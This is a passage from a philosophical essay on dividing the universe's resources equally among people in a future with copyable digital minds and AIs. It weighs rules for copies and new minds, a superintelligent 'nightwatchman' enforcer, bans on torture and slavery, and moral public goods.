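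Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes evolutionary pressures that could strengthen this effect. These pressures would favour groups of related emulations (software versions of human brains) whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could easily pool its members' shares.

Several readers proposed that CEV give similar minds less weight, so that the trillion copies would count as little more than one person. But ordinary people who agree with one another would also lose influence. One reader compared this to an election in which every party gets one vote, however many supporters it has. If equal shares were adjusted in the same way, a million members of the same church might receive less than a million people who disagreed about everything.

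CEV could instead weight minds by how much computing they do or how much unique experience they have. Dr. Evil's stored copies would then count for little, since they aren't running. But people who could afford more computers would have more influence.

Another suggestion was to extrapolate all the humans who could exist, so that creating some of them wouldn't affect the result. Someone would then have to define which possible minds are human. If the designers chose a typical human mind and included everything close to it, their choice could decide the result. If they used the average of existing minds instead, Dr. Evil's copies would dominate it.

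One reader argued that nothing had gone wrong, because if nearly all conscious beings were copies of Dr. Evil, the copies' wishes would matter most. Another replied that letting him make the copies harms everyone who already exists, and suggested deterring him by promising in advance to destroy the copies. That would mean threatening to kill a trillion people, nearly all of whom might have done nothing wrong and would only remember his plan.

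Copying can also distort the count by accident. One commenter imagined a scientist who makes trillions of copies of himself, has each test a different hypothesis, and then merges or discards them. If the count took place while the copies were working, he might receive most of the universe.

### When digital minds benefit more than humans

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) treat easy copying as one of several reasons why digital minds could have very strong claims to resources. Digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, or enjoy intense pleasure without getting bored. They could also need far fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

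Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They say that, on a simple utilitarian view, people should transfer everything to such beings and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them.

The critique *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the possibility that one mind benefits more than any human with the possibility that many ordinary minds together outweigh humanity. Under equal shares, a super-beneficiary gets R/N like everybody else, even if it would enjoy a second share a thousand times more than a human would. Equal shares therefore protect humans from beings with enormous individual needs or pleasures, but not from enormous numbers of beings.

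Shulman and Bostrom see the same problem in ordinary politics. If every digital mind were entitled to a basic income, the equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money went wherever it did the most good, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's. Digital minds could also form a huge majority of voters and then change the property system.

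Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative principles, that a society able to mass-produce minds loyal to any cause must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging whether such limits are fair to digital minds by asking what people would accept for themselves. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict its use, perhaps by rationing permits or requiring endowments. People who duplicated themselves might have to divide their votes, as in the proposal for parents and children in the last section. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules for digital minds may then be acceptable too.

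### Four rules for new minds

The allocator could count only the minds that exist at the start, give each original person and their copies a single share to hold jointly, split the original's share among the copies, or require whoever makes a new mind to provide it with resources.

Suppose 100 people divide 100 units equally. Ana makes 99 copies of herself. Ben designs 99 new minds that share his values but have different memories and personalities. A thief, who is also one of the 100, scans Chen's brain without permission and makes 99 copies of him. The table shows the result of each rule, assuming that a mind that isn't a copy of anyone counts as a new person unless the rule excludes it. In the last row, Ana, Ben and the thief divide their shares as equally as they can.

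| Rule | Ana's group of 100 | Ben's group of 100 | Chen's group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind counts | 25.2 units | 25.2 units | 25.2 units |
| Only minds that exist at the start count | Ana has 1, her copies nothing | Ben has 1, his new minds nothing | Chen has 1, his copies nothing |
| One joint share per original person | 0.5 between them | 50.3 units | 0.5 between them |
| Original's share split among copies | 0.005 each | 50.3 units | 0.005 each |
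| Makers endow new minds | 0.01 each | 0.01 each | Chen has 1, his copies about 0.01 each from the thief |

Ben gains the most from the two rules that target copies. The rules stop Ana's and Chen's copies from adding to the number of shares, but Ben's 99 designed minds each receive a full share, so his group gets half of everything. A rule that applies only to copies would encourage people to make minds that aren't quite copies.

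#### Counting only minds that exist at the start

This rule prevents Ben and Ana from gaining anything if the count happens before the copying. Dr. Evil made his copies before CEV began, so the rule would not have stopped him. The allocator could count people as of an earlier date, but one LessWrong reader asked why the population of 2000 would be a fairer choice than that of 1900, since some groups had grown faster than others in between. A date before anyone can copy a human mind would at least prevent this trick.

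The rule is very hard on the copies. Ana's copies might live for a million years, become completely different people, and still own nothing beyond what she gave them. A stolen copy of Chen would remember the marriage and the star systems as his own, then learn that they belonged to the original Chen.

#### One joint share per original person

The July 2026 critic of *AI 2040* suggested this rule in reply to the commenter who worried about cloning. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for it. They suggest that closely related instances of an AI might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. They argue that society already holds people responsible for what they did years ago, and that such instances may have more in common than a person has with their younger self.

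Joint ownership makes sense for two copies who separated this morning, but less sense once they disagree. If 60 of the Anas wanted cities in their star system and 40 wanted it left wild, they would need a way to decide, and a vote would let the 60 overrule the 40. Joint ownership would then recreate the problem within Ana's group that equal shares were supposed to solve.

The commenter also asked about people who reproduce very quickly and align their offspring with themselves, perhaps in secret. The author replied that forcing values on offspring who weren't clones might violate the universal rights described in the epilogue to the AI Futures Project's scenario. That would cover a parent who brainwashed a child. But Ben gave his minds his values when he designed them, so he never had to make them give up others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who programs a mind has to give it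 some preferences, and there may be no natural default.

#### Splitting the original's share

Separate portions would let each Ana live by her own values after the copies diverged. Children don't choose how many siblings they have, but each Ana remembers deciding to make copies and knowing that this would shrink her portion, so she would have less reason to complain about its size.

The allocator would have to decide how to divide a share when a copy makes more copies. Suppose Ana splits into two, and one of the two then makes 98 more. If all 100 instances get equal portions of Ana's original share, the one who stopped copying keeps only 1 percent of it. If each person must instead divide their own portion when they copy themselves, she keeps half. The second method is much safer for her because the other copies can't shrink her portion.

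This rule would let someone ruin Chen without seizing any of his star systems. They could copy him 999 times without his consent, leaving him with a thousandth of his share. An unpopular dissenter would be an obvious target. The allocator could exempt people from sharing with copies they hadn't agreed to, but someone else would then have to provide for those copies.

#### Requiring makers to endow new minds

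Making the thief provide for them is fairer to Chen. Ana and Ben also have to provide for the minds they create from their own shares, so neither can increase their group's total by making more minds. The allocator doesn't have to decide whether a new mind is a copy, a near-copy or something entirely new. It also doesn't matter how much the new minds later diverge, since each already has its own property.

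A scientist with trillions of temporary copies might still need a special arrangement. He could set aside a small amount of resources for each copy in case it chose to go on living, and take them back from those that agreed to merge.

The thief's copies are poor because one share has to support all 99. If the allocator gave each copy a full share by reducing everyone else's, Chen and the thief could stage the theft and split the proceeds. If it gave the copies no help, the thief could make a trillion of them and leave each with almost nothing. The allocator would therefore have to prevent people from running minds they didn't have the resources to endow, as the last section suggested for parents in general.

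Protecting digital minds requires checking what happens inside people's computers. Forethought points out that, from space, a computer running copies of a person might look much the same as one running minds designed only for pleasure. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector that would report any crime and then forget everything else it saw. An inspector could also look for stolen minds. Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping or human trafficking.

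Of the four rules, endowment by makers handles the three cases best. But it needs a reliable first count, and it protects only the resources the allocator has already divided. If the allocator guaranteed people a fifth of all resources and left the rest to a joint decision, Ana could give each copy a tiny endowment and still fill the electorate with copies. With 99 percent of the votes, her group might control nearly 80 percent of everything on top of its guaranteed share. To prevent this, the rule would have to make Ana share her vote with her copies, as well as her property.

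Even one reliable count of digital minds could be difficult. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too anthropomorphic, and that it adapts the spirit of human rights without questioning underlying categories such as the individual. Two digital minds might share most of their memory and store only their differences separately, as some computer programs do today. It isn't obvious whether they would be one person or two, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether even an exact copy is a new person. Requiring endowments makes this uncertainty matter less, because dividing a group into more individuals doesn't bring it more resources.

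### Should an AI that is nobody's copy get a share?

The best argument for including AIs is that some of them may matter morally in the same way humans do. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They endorse two principles of non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If humans are entitled to a share because of their moral status, an AI with the same status has a claim too.

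Not every AI would necessarily qualify. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, says it is reasonable to be very uncertain whether the designs that produce consciousness will have any commercial value. But if companies have reasons to build conscious AIs, easy copying could produce a population explosion.

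In a LessWrong discussion of CEV, one participant imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings were human. He thought the AI in charge would clearly be wrong not to treat the values of the other three-quarters as a primary concern. Another participant replied that CEV includes humans because they are the ones who have to agree before anyone builds it, and that anyone who cares about AIs or animals can use their own influence to help them.

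Under equal shares, people could likewise give AIs part of what they own. But the AIs would then depend on the goodwill of others, and equal shares are meant to spare dissenters that dependence. The argument from bargaining could also work against humans if AIs became more powerful than them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing claims on bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

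The case against giving every AI a share is that whoever builds the AIs can choose how many to build and what they value. If a company built 8 trillion AIs and each received an equal share, all of humanity would hold about 0.1 percent of the resources. By choosing the AIs' values, the company could determine how the other 99.9 percent was used. Extrapolation might not prevent this, because the company could give its AIs values that would remain after extrapolation.

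This is a strong reason not to let new AIs take shares from everyone else, but it doesn't show that they deserve nothing. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that copies from an illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power despite having the same moral status as other minds. If the company's owners had to give each AI a share out of their own, the company could include as many AIs as it liked without taking anything from other people.

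AIs that exist before the division are harder to provide for, since nobody has a share yet. The allocator could reserve a fixed fraction of resources for all of them together, however many there are. Building more AIs would then reduce what other AIs get but not what humans get, although companies might still compete to make their own AIs the most numerous.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They estimate that a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries, while most humans might consider it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything. If there are 2 × 10²¹ stars, as estimated earlier, each of 8 billion people would get 25 million stars, one ten-thousandth of what they would get if humans divided all the stars equally.

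*Propositions* includes two possible guarantees. Existing humans might together control about 10 percent of all resources, broadly distributed, an average of 25 billion stars each. Alternatively, each person might get at least one quadrillionth of the total, or about 2 million stars. Even this smaller guarantee would need a limit on copying, because if every copy were entitled to it, one person's copies could claim all the resources in the universe after 50 doublings.

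Humans would also need a way to keep their portion once digital minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would build their successors to want the same. They consider whether it is wrong to design minds that will consent, and argue that it may be less objectionable than engineering a child's values. For a dissenter, the more practical worry is who designs that majority, because the method that could produce trillions of minds committed to protecting everyone's share could also be used to create minds who agree that the dissenter shouldn't have one.

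## What if the use of one share harms or offends other people?

An owner could run an experiment that destroys a neighbour's stars. An allocator that protects shares already has a reason to stop this, because it would damage another claimant's share. An owner could also create people in order to torture them, which would happen entirely inside one share and to victims who might not be claimants. Or an owner could build cities that the neighbours find hideous but that injure nobody.

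### Damage to other people's shares

Some of the damage could happen before anyone settles anywhere. If people may keep whatever they reach first, each has a reason to launch more and faster probes, even if powering them uses up stars. Forethought calls this "burning the cosmic commons". It isn't sure how quickly anyone could turn a star's energy into speed, but thinks that in the worst case the race could destroy much of what the universe might be worth. Settlers who wanted only to acquire and consume would also spread furthest.

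A probe travelling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light has about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one travelling at 99 percent, but on a journey of a million light-years it arrives only about 9,000 years sooner. The difference hardly matters except to those racing for a galaxy, because the first to arrive gets all of it.

Equal shares remove most of the motive for racing if the allocator assigns the galaxies before the probes leave, because nobody then gains by arriving early at somebody else's galaxy. Owners might still hurry to reach their own galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach, but the fuel would come out of their own shares.

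Physical disasters are harder to contain. In one hypothetical case, called vacuum decay, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough experiment might start a bubble of different physics that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter it reaches. No warning could arrive before the bubble did. Forethought hopes this is physically impossible, and nobody knows how much energy it would take. If one star's output were enough, every owner of 250 billion stars could do it. If it took a whole galaxy's output, limiting how many resources people could combine might prevent it.

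Even a very unlikely disaster becomes likely if enough people can cause it. Suppose there are 100 billion settled star systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing one. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system does so is about 10 percent in the first century, 63 percent within 1,000 years, and more than 99.99 percent within 10,000 years. Forethought considers some such failure statistically inevitable across billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly drift apart.

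The calculation depends heavily on star systems behaving independently. If nearly all advanced civilisations come to agree that they shouldn't gamble with the universe, the danger could be far smaller. Sending the same AI to every star system might also keep the systems' behaviour similar, but any mistake in that AI would then be in every system.

Yampolskiy's simulated universes would avoid the problem in another way, as long as the people inside couldn't control anything outside. Those people could run any experiment they liked on simulated physics. But an owner who wanted to live among real stars wouldn't accept a simulation as a substitute.

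### Why punishment comes too late

Neighbours might take millions of years to learn of an attack, and the same delay weakens punishment for other harms. After vacuum decay, nobody would be left to punish. Neighbours who learned that an owner was torturing people might be unable to stop the torture, because defending a star system may be much easier than conquering one.

Even an ordinary broken promise does more damage when the parties are far apart. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out about two million years later. Earl can then stop producing hedonium, but Andy has already had two million years of it without keeping his side of the deal. Andy's other trading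 partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

### What the nightwatchman would do

Forethought would therefore send enforcement along with the settlers, as the superintelligent nightwatchman that travels on every probe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The scheme works roughly as follows:

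1. People choose the nightwatchman's design and rules before any probe leaves the solar system. They might wait until technology is close to its limits, when they would know better which dangers it has to prevent.
2. Once a probe has founded a colony, its nightwatchman checks that any new superintelligence there either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
3. Before another probe leaves with its own copy of the nightwatchman, the existing one makes sure that the probe obeys any rules against wasteful racing.
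4. Inside the colony, it enforces a narrow code that protects property rights and forbids people to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. To do this, the nightwatchman or a trusted delegate inspects how people use computers and other resources.
5. People in different star systems can ask it to enforce their contracts. Earl could ask Andy's nightwatchman to confirm that the copies were really running.
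6. Legitimate authorities can update the rules. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, or somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe, all the nightwatchmen receive the change.

Forethought also considers letting it collect taxes for common aims. Enforcement could be stricter for some rules than others, since a little tax evasion does limited damage but even one case of vacuum decay would be unacceptable.

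Forethought wants the universal code to be 100 percent reliable. It accepts that nobody can build such a system today, but suggests that backups, error correction and formally verified software might make one possible. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. That could help with a rule such as "no probe leaves without a copy", which engineers could state exactly. It would help much less with a ban on astronomical suffering, because a proof can't show that the specification describes suffering correctly.

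Nothing can return to Earth from about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies, so settlers there could never send back a ballot on updates to the prohibitions. They might still receive new laws from Earth for a while. If votes near Earth counted as legitimate, most of the settled universe could be subject to prohibitions that its inhabitants had no chance to oppose.

### Forethought's own worries

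Forethought is glad that no past government could lock in its laws the way a nightwatchman could. A broad code that was hard to change could stop moral and social progress. People might find ways around a narrow code, or rewrite an easily changed one for bad purposes. Forethought would want careful reflection before any final version.

Other ways of preventing catastrophe, such as converting the universe to hedonium or letting one very wise AI make all the important decisions in every star system, would fix much more in advance. The nightwatchman may be close to the least interference that keeps everyone safe. This is a good defence of a short code, but each new prohibition weakens the defence.

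The choice between identical and varied nightwatchmen depends on what kind of failure people fear most. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony used the same design, there would be a 1 percent chance that they all failed together. With 100 independent designs, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 63 percent, but on average only 1 percent of the designs would be flawed. Variety therefore makes sense for failures that stay inside one star system, but less sense for vacuum decay, because a single faulty nightwatchman could let one colony destroy all the others.

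The surveillance would remain even if every nightwatchman worked perfectly. Forethought concedes that this might make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom or privacy. It wouldn't trust any present government with such power, since tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find political dissidents.

To limit the surveillance, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. On some plausible theories of the universe's future, the great majority of lives would come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But Forethought notes that this wouldn't prevent suffering, because a cruel owner could wait until the nightwatchman had switched off.

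### Suffering that stays inside a share

An allocator could protect every claimant perfectly and still produce a terrible result. Suppose the owners of 99 percent of all resources create 1 unit of good with each unit of resources. The owners of the other 1 percent create beings who suffer, which counts as −100 per unit. On average, each unit of resources then yields:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

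No claimant has lost anything, but the total is slightly worse than an empty universe. The numbers are the same as in the random-dictator threat, where the 99 percent could bargain their way out of hell, but here the suffering takes place. Majority rule would do better. The 99 percent could vote to stop the cruelty, and the average would be 0.99 even if the other 1 percent of resources then produced nothing.

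More generally, if a fraction f of resources goes into suffering that is h times as bad as an equal amount of ordinary use is good, the total falls below zero when f is greater than 1/(1 + h). That threshold is just under 1 percent of resources if h is 100, and about one part in 10,000 if h is 10,000. Nobody knows what h would be, since it depends both on how intense suffering can become and on how people should weigh it against happiness. If h were 1, the total in the example would be 0.98, but the victims would still have a serious complaint, so a positive total doesn't justify leaving them unprotected.

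Extrapolation might leave very few people who want suffering for its own sake, but suffering as a by-product seems more likely. An owner who loves nature might fill thousands of planets with wild animals, including parasites and prey that starve or are eaten alive. A historian might rerun the Middle Ages with conscious inhabitants because actors wouldn't be accurate enough. Making a prediction could also cause suffering, if a computer modelled a frightened person in so much detail that the model felt fear too. The allocator would have to avoid this when it simulated people to work out their extrapolated volitions.

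Some victims would gain protection if they counted as claimants. The rule that makers must give resources to the new minds they create would make a created person an owner. If that person also owned their body and mind, torturing them would be an attack on another claimant, just like attacking a neighbour. But the allocator might not count animals, and it could fail to recognise unfamiliar kinds of digital minds. A direct ban on cruelty would protect these beings without giving each of them a share.

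### Defining slavery and torture

AI 2040's *Plan A* forbids slavery and torture in space. Even *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, which attacks the plan's sale of claims to space, strongly agrees with the epilogue's idea of universal rights.

Both words are hard to define for every possible mind. According to the supplement on space governance, even advanced AIs might need to think for some time about where the boundaries lie. It is hard to say what makes an experience negative, and whether some suffering is acceptable because a very good life requires it. Most people wouldn't call it torture to let a marathon runner finish in pain, or to have a child who will one day grieve for its parents. But the owner of a share could abuse the same reasoning by claiming that a lifetime of misery gave their subjects depth of character.

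Slavery is no easier to handle. Suppose Ana agrees to make a copy of herself that will work for a year without pay and then delete itself. The copy remembers agreeing but may no longer want to go through with it. Or suppose an owner designs a mind that wants nothing except to serve. It never asks to leave, but only because its owner chose its wishes. If a ban on slavery protected only people who objected, owners could easily get around it by designing people who wouldn't object.

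One reader of the scenario asked why its AIs should only define torture. The reader argued that AIs good enough at philosophy to do that could probably solve most other moral problems soon afterwards, and that people could ask them what an ideal civilisation would look like before negotiating over space. One of the scenario's writers largely agreed and favoured leaving most of these questions to the AIs, explaining that its specific rules were meant to show what a solution might look like. The writer also agreed that making AIs this competent at philosophy could be very difficult and might not happen by default.

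This answer should worry a dissenter, because an AI that could tell everyone what an ideal civilisation looked like would give the majority a strong argument for building it everywhere. Equal shares need a further principle, that people may live in ways that even a very wise adviser considers worse, provided they don't victimise anyone.

A right to leave could protect people where definitions fail. AI 2040 doesn't specify one, but people discussing it have suggested adding one. If residents could ask the nightwatchman for passage, they wouldn't have to prove that their treatment amounted to slavery. But they would need somewhere to go and enough resources to live there. An owner could satisfy a badly written rule by letting residents leave for empty space. The allocator could prevent this by making each owner set aside a portion for every resident to take with them. Even that wouldn't help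 people who had never heard of anywhere else, or whose makers had designed them not to want to leave.

Someone also has to check what owners do, because full ownership of a galaxy includes the right to keep other people out, and an owner could use that right to hide torture. Owners might instead accept audits that reveal only whether anyone is suffering. An owner who controlled the audit could falsify it, while outsiders who controlled it could invent a crime as an excuse to seize the galaxy. Several auditors would make both kinds of cheating harder, but they could collude, and an unpopular owner might have trouble finding one willing to defend them. Alternatively, the owner and the neighbours could design an auditor together, but it would have to be intelligent enough to notice attempts to deceive it.

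### Owners who lock in a dogma

In the forum discussion of AI 2040, one commenter doubted that it was a good idea to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The commenter thought bans on slavery and torture wouldn't be nearly enough, because so much potential good would still be wasted.

Another participant answered that the likely alternative was an all-out war over whose ideas would control the future. People once fought many wars over religion, and each side thought a victory by the other would be terrible, but agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other arrangements. The participant also expected dogmas to change, and would be surprised if settlers kept exactly the same beliefs for more than a couple of thousand years, which is very short compared with the lifetime of a galaxy.

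The obvious difficulty is that settlers will have AI. A third person pointed out that a believer could tell an AI assistant "keep me faithful", and it might do so extremely well. The defender of live-and-let-live thought few people would both plan carefully for superintelligence and hold an orthodoxy that ruled out all change. The critic replied that nobody would have to plan anything, because among billions of believers someone would try it, and others would copy them to prove their own loyalty.

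The critic is more convincing on this point. Old dogmas changed partly because parents failed to pass them on exactly and children met people who disagreed. An AI that prevented both would remove the reason to expect dogmas to change again. But this doesn't refute the case for tolerance, since the winner of a war over ideas could use the same technology to lock in its own beliefs everywhere.

The defender suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. Under an extrapolated-volition design, the allocator could apply a similar rule automatically, because it would make a person's faith permanent only if they would still want that after learning more. The rule would be harder to apply to children, because every parent influences what a child believes. A ban on brainwashing could cover a drug that makes doubt impossible, a school that teaches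 only one religion, or an ordinary bedtime prayer.

One critic of *AI 2040* worried that if China received a fraction of the universe to govern as it liked, a dictator might end up with power over as many as 10⁵² future people. The critic thought this would be wrong even if their lives were good overall. Dividing resources by person instead of by country would help, because a dictator would start with only one share and couldn't rule the other claimants. But if a country with 1.4 billion people could fill its portion with 10⁵² inhabitants, one person's share could still hold about 7 × 10⁴² of them. The share's owner might then rule far more people than have ever lived.

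### When everyone prefers something else

Mere dislike can also cause conflict, although these cases seem simpler because the neighbours can ignore what they dislike if nobody suffers. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even a small amount of private control can conflict with what everyone prefers.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. If the prude won't, the neighbour would rather read it himself than leave it unread. The table shows how they rank the three outcomes.

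| Who reads the book | Prude's ranking | Neighbour's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Best | Worst |
| The prude | Middle | Best |
| The neighbour | Worst | Middle |

If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the neighbour reads it and the prude doesn't. But both would prefer the prude to read it instead of the neighbour.

A ruler who wanted to respect both private control and unanimous preferences would find that every outcome is worse than some other one. The neighbour reading the book is better than nobody reading it, because the neighbour wants to read it and that is his choice. Nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to read it and that is his choice. The prude reading it is better than the neighbour reading it, because both men prefer that. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can always follow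 unanimous preferences and also let even two people each decide one private matter.

The same conflict can arise over galaxies. Vera wants stars left wild and Max wants cities, but each cares more about the other's galaxy than their own. If each decides alone, Vera keeps her galaxy wild and Max builds cities in his. Both would prefer cities in Vera's galaxy and wild stars in Max's.

Vera and Max can solve this by swapping galaxies, but the prude and his neighbour can't swap minds. They would need a contract in which the prude promised to read the book and the neighbour promised not to. Someone would then have to check that the prude really read it and that the neighbour never did. A nightwatchman could do this, but enforcing the contract would give it a reason to monitor both people's private lives.

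Nozick replied to Sen that rights settle certain matters first, and a society chooses only among the options that remain. Rights are therefore not weighed against people's preferences in a single ranking. Equal shares work the same way. The allocator lets Vera decide about her galaxy without asking how Max would rank the results, so it avoids Sen's circular ranking. Unless the two owners can agree on a trade, they will sometimes end up with an outcome that both like less than another.

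That may not be much of a loss. The prude wants to read the book only to keep it from his neighbour, and the neighbour gives up his turn only to improve the prude. Their agreement is based entirely on preferences about each other's reading, and it isn't clear that an allocator should try to satisfy those.

### Should disapproval count?

Dworkin thought a government that decides by adding up preferences should leave out external preferences like these. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he considers a choice between building a theatre and a swimming pool. Some people who don't swim favour the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre is immoral.

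Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that 40 people want to use the theatre, 30 want to swim, and another 30 would do neither but approve of swimmers. If everybody's preference counts, the pool wins by 60 to 40. If only preferences about one's own life count, the theatre wins by 40 to 30. Dworkin described the first result as a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's good opinion of them as well as from their own wish to swim.

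Racism makes the objection more serious. If enough people think members of another race should get less medicine, adding up everyone's preferences could justify withholding it from patients who need it most. Those patients would be denied medicine because other people despised them, even though the calculation was supposed to treat everybody equally.

Dworkin didn't think ordinary politics could separate personal preferences from external ones, since a ballot doesn't record why someone voted as they did. He saw individual rights as protection against decisions that external preferences would probably determine. An allocator that knew everyone's extrapolated volition might be able to separate the two kinds directly. Some wishes would still be hard to classify. A person who wants to live among fellow believers has a preference about their own life, but satisfying it depends on what the neighbours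 believe.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this argument in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979). Someone who supports the pool without wanting to swim is still one person with one preference, so counting that preference doesn't count any swimmer twice. Leaving out external preferences could also hurt a minority, because it would ignore people outside the group who want its members to be free.

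The reply matters even more when an owner creates victims. If Vera learns that Max is torturing people in his galaxy, her wish for him to stop is an external preference, a preference about what somebody else does. An allocator that ignored all external preferences would have to ignore her wish, just as it would ignore that of someone who merely hates Max's architecture.

The best way to tell the two complaints apart is to imagine that nobody outside Max's galaxy knows what happens there. The complaint about his buildings would disappear, but his torture victims would still be in agony, and their wish for it to end would concern their own lives. The allocator can therefore ban torture without giving any weight to Vera's feelings, as long as it counts the victims' feelings.

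The test protects dissenters from many kinds of disapproval, but someone who thinks untouched stars have value in themselves will still believe Max's cities destroy that value, whether or not anybody knows. Since the cities have no victim, that person can keep only their own stars wild. The test is also hard to apply to Max's contented servants, who have no complaint because he designed them not to have one. To object on their behalf, the allocator would need a standard for a good life other than what the servants want.

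### Who writes the prohibitions?

Every prohibition considered here could prevent something dreadful. A majority could also use each of them to restrict people who have harmed nobody.

| Prohibition | Whom it could protect | How a majority could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that might destroy the universe | Everyone within reach | Call an unpopular group's research or heavy industry too dangerous |
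| Severe suffering | Created minds and animals | Close wild planets, or forbid births without modern medicine |
| Slavery | People who can't leave | Break up a religious order whose members promise lifelong obedience |
| Brainwashing | Children and designed minds | Take children away from parents with unpopular beliefs |

Some of the uses in the last column might be right. A planet full of starving animals may be worse than an empty one, and a vow of obedience can hide coercion. But a majority would claim to be protecting victims whether it had a good reason or was acting on prejudice.

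Making new bans hard to pass doesn't solve this. If a ban required 99 percent approval, any group of 2 percent could block it, whether to protect its monasteries or its torture chambers. A stricter procedure would require anyone proposing a ban to identify a being that the practice injures, and to show that the injury would remain if every outsider stopped caring. This would stop many bans based only on disgust. But the majority could still decide which beings have feelings and which promises are voluntary, and those decisions would settle most of the hard cases.

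Mistakes would also be harder to escape. On Earth, dissenters have often survived bad laws by hiding from officials or moving to another country, but neither would work with an incorruptible nightwatchman on every probe.

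## What is lost when each person's share is spent separately?

Owners can obey every prohibition and still spend their shares in a way that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates this with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a made-up name for whatever everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the same amount of consensium, and hardly values simulations of other people at all.

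Let a galaxy of simulations be worth 1 to its owner and a galaxy of consensium 0.001 to everybody. People who decide alone choose simulations, and each gets 1. If all of them switched, each would get a million galaxies' worth of consensium:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Consensium is a moral public good, an outcome that many people value wherever it occurs and whoever pays for it. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods, using charity as his example. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance.

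Forethought warns against futures in which individuals have total control of their own resources, which the simplest equal-share guarantee would create. But it doesn't want fewer owners. A single owner of all million galaxies would value them at 1,000,000 if they held simulations and at 1,000 if they held consensium, and would choose simulations. Consensium becomes a worthwhile trade only when many people own galaxies, because each can then give up one galaxy in return for a million galaxies of consensium.

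### Why owners wouldn't simply give

An owner who switches alone loses 1 and gains 0.001. If the other 999,999 owners have already switched, an owner gets 1,000.999 by keeping the simulations and 1,000 by switching. Keeping them is better by 0.999 whatever the others do, so everyone keeps them and ends up with 1.

Charging people for the benefit wouldn't help either. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because ships that wanted the full benefit had to enter the harbour. But an owner who pays nothing can still be glad that a happy civilisation exists in someone else's galaxy. Social pressure can make people contribute, though Forethought expects it to work mainly in communities of hundreds or thousands. Such pressure also tends to fall hardest on people with unpopular views.

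A more detailed example in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* includes ordinary needs. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is the dollars they spend on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. The table shows how they would spend the money.

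| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each equal owner has $10,000. Acting alone, each spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations, because after $400 another dollar of basics adds only 0.025, the same as a dollar of simulations. If everyone acts together, one person's extra dollar brings $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 to that person, so each spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium. Switching to consensium takes at least 5 billion people, because each values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion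 somewhat plausible.

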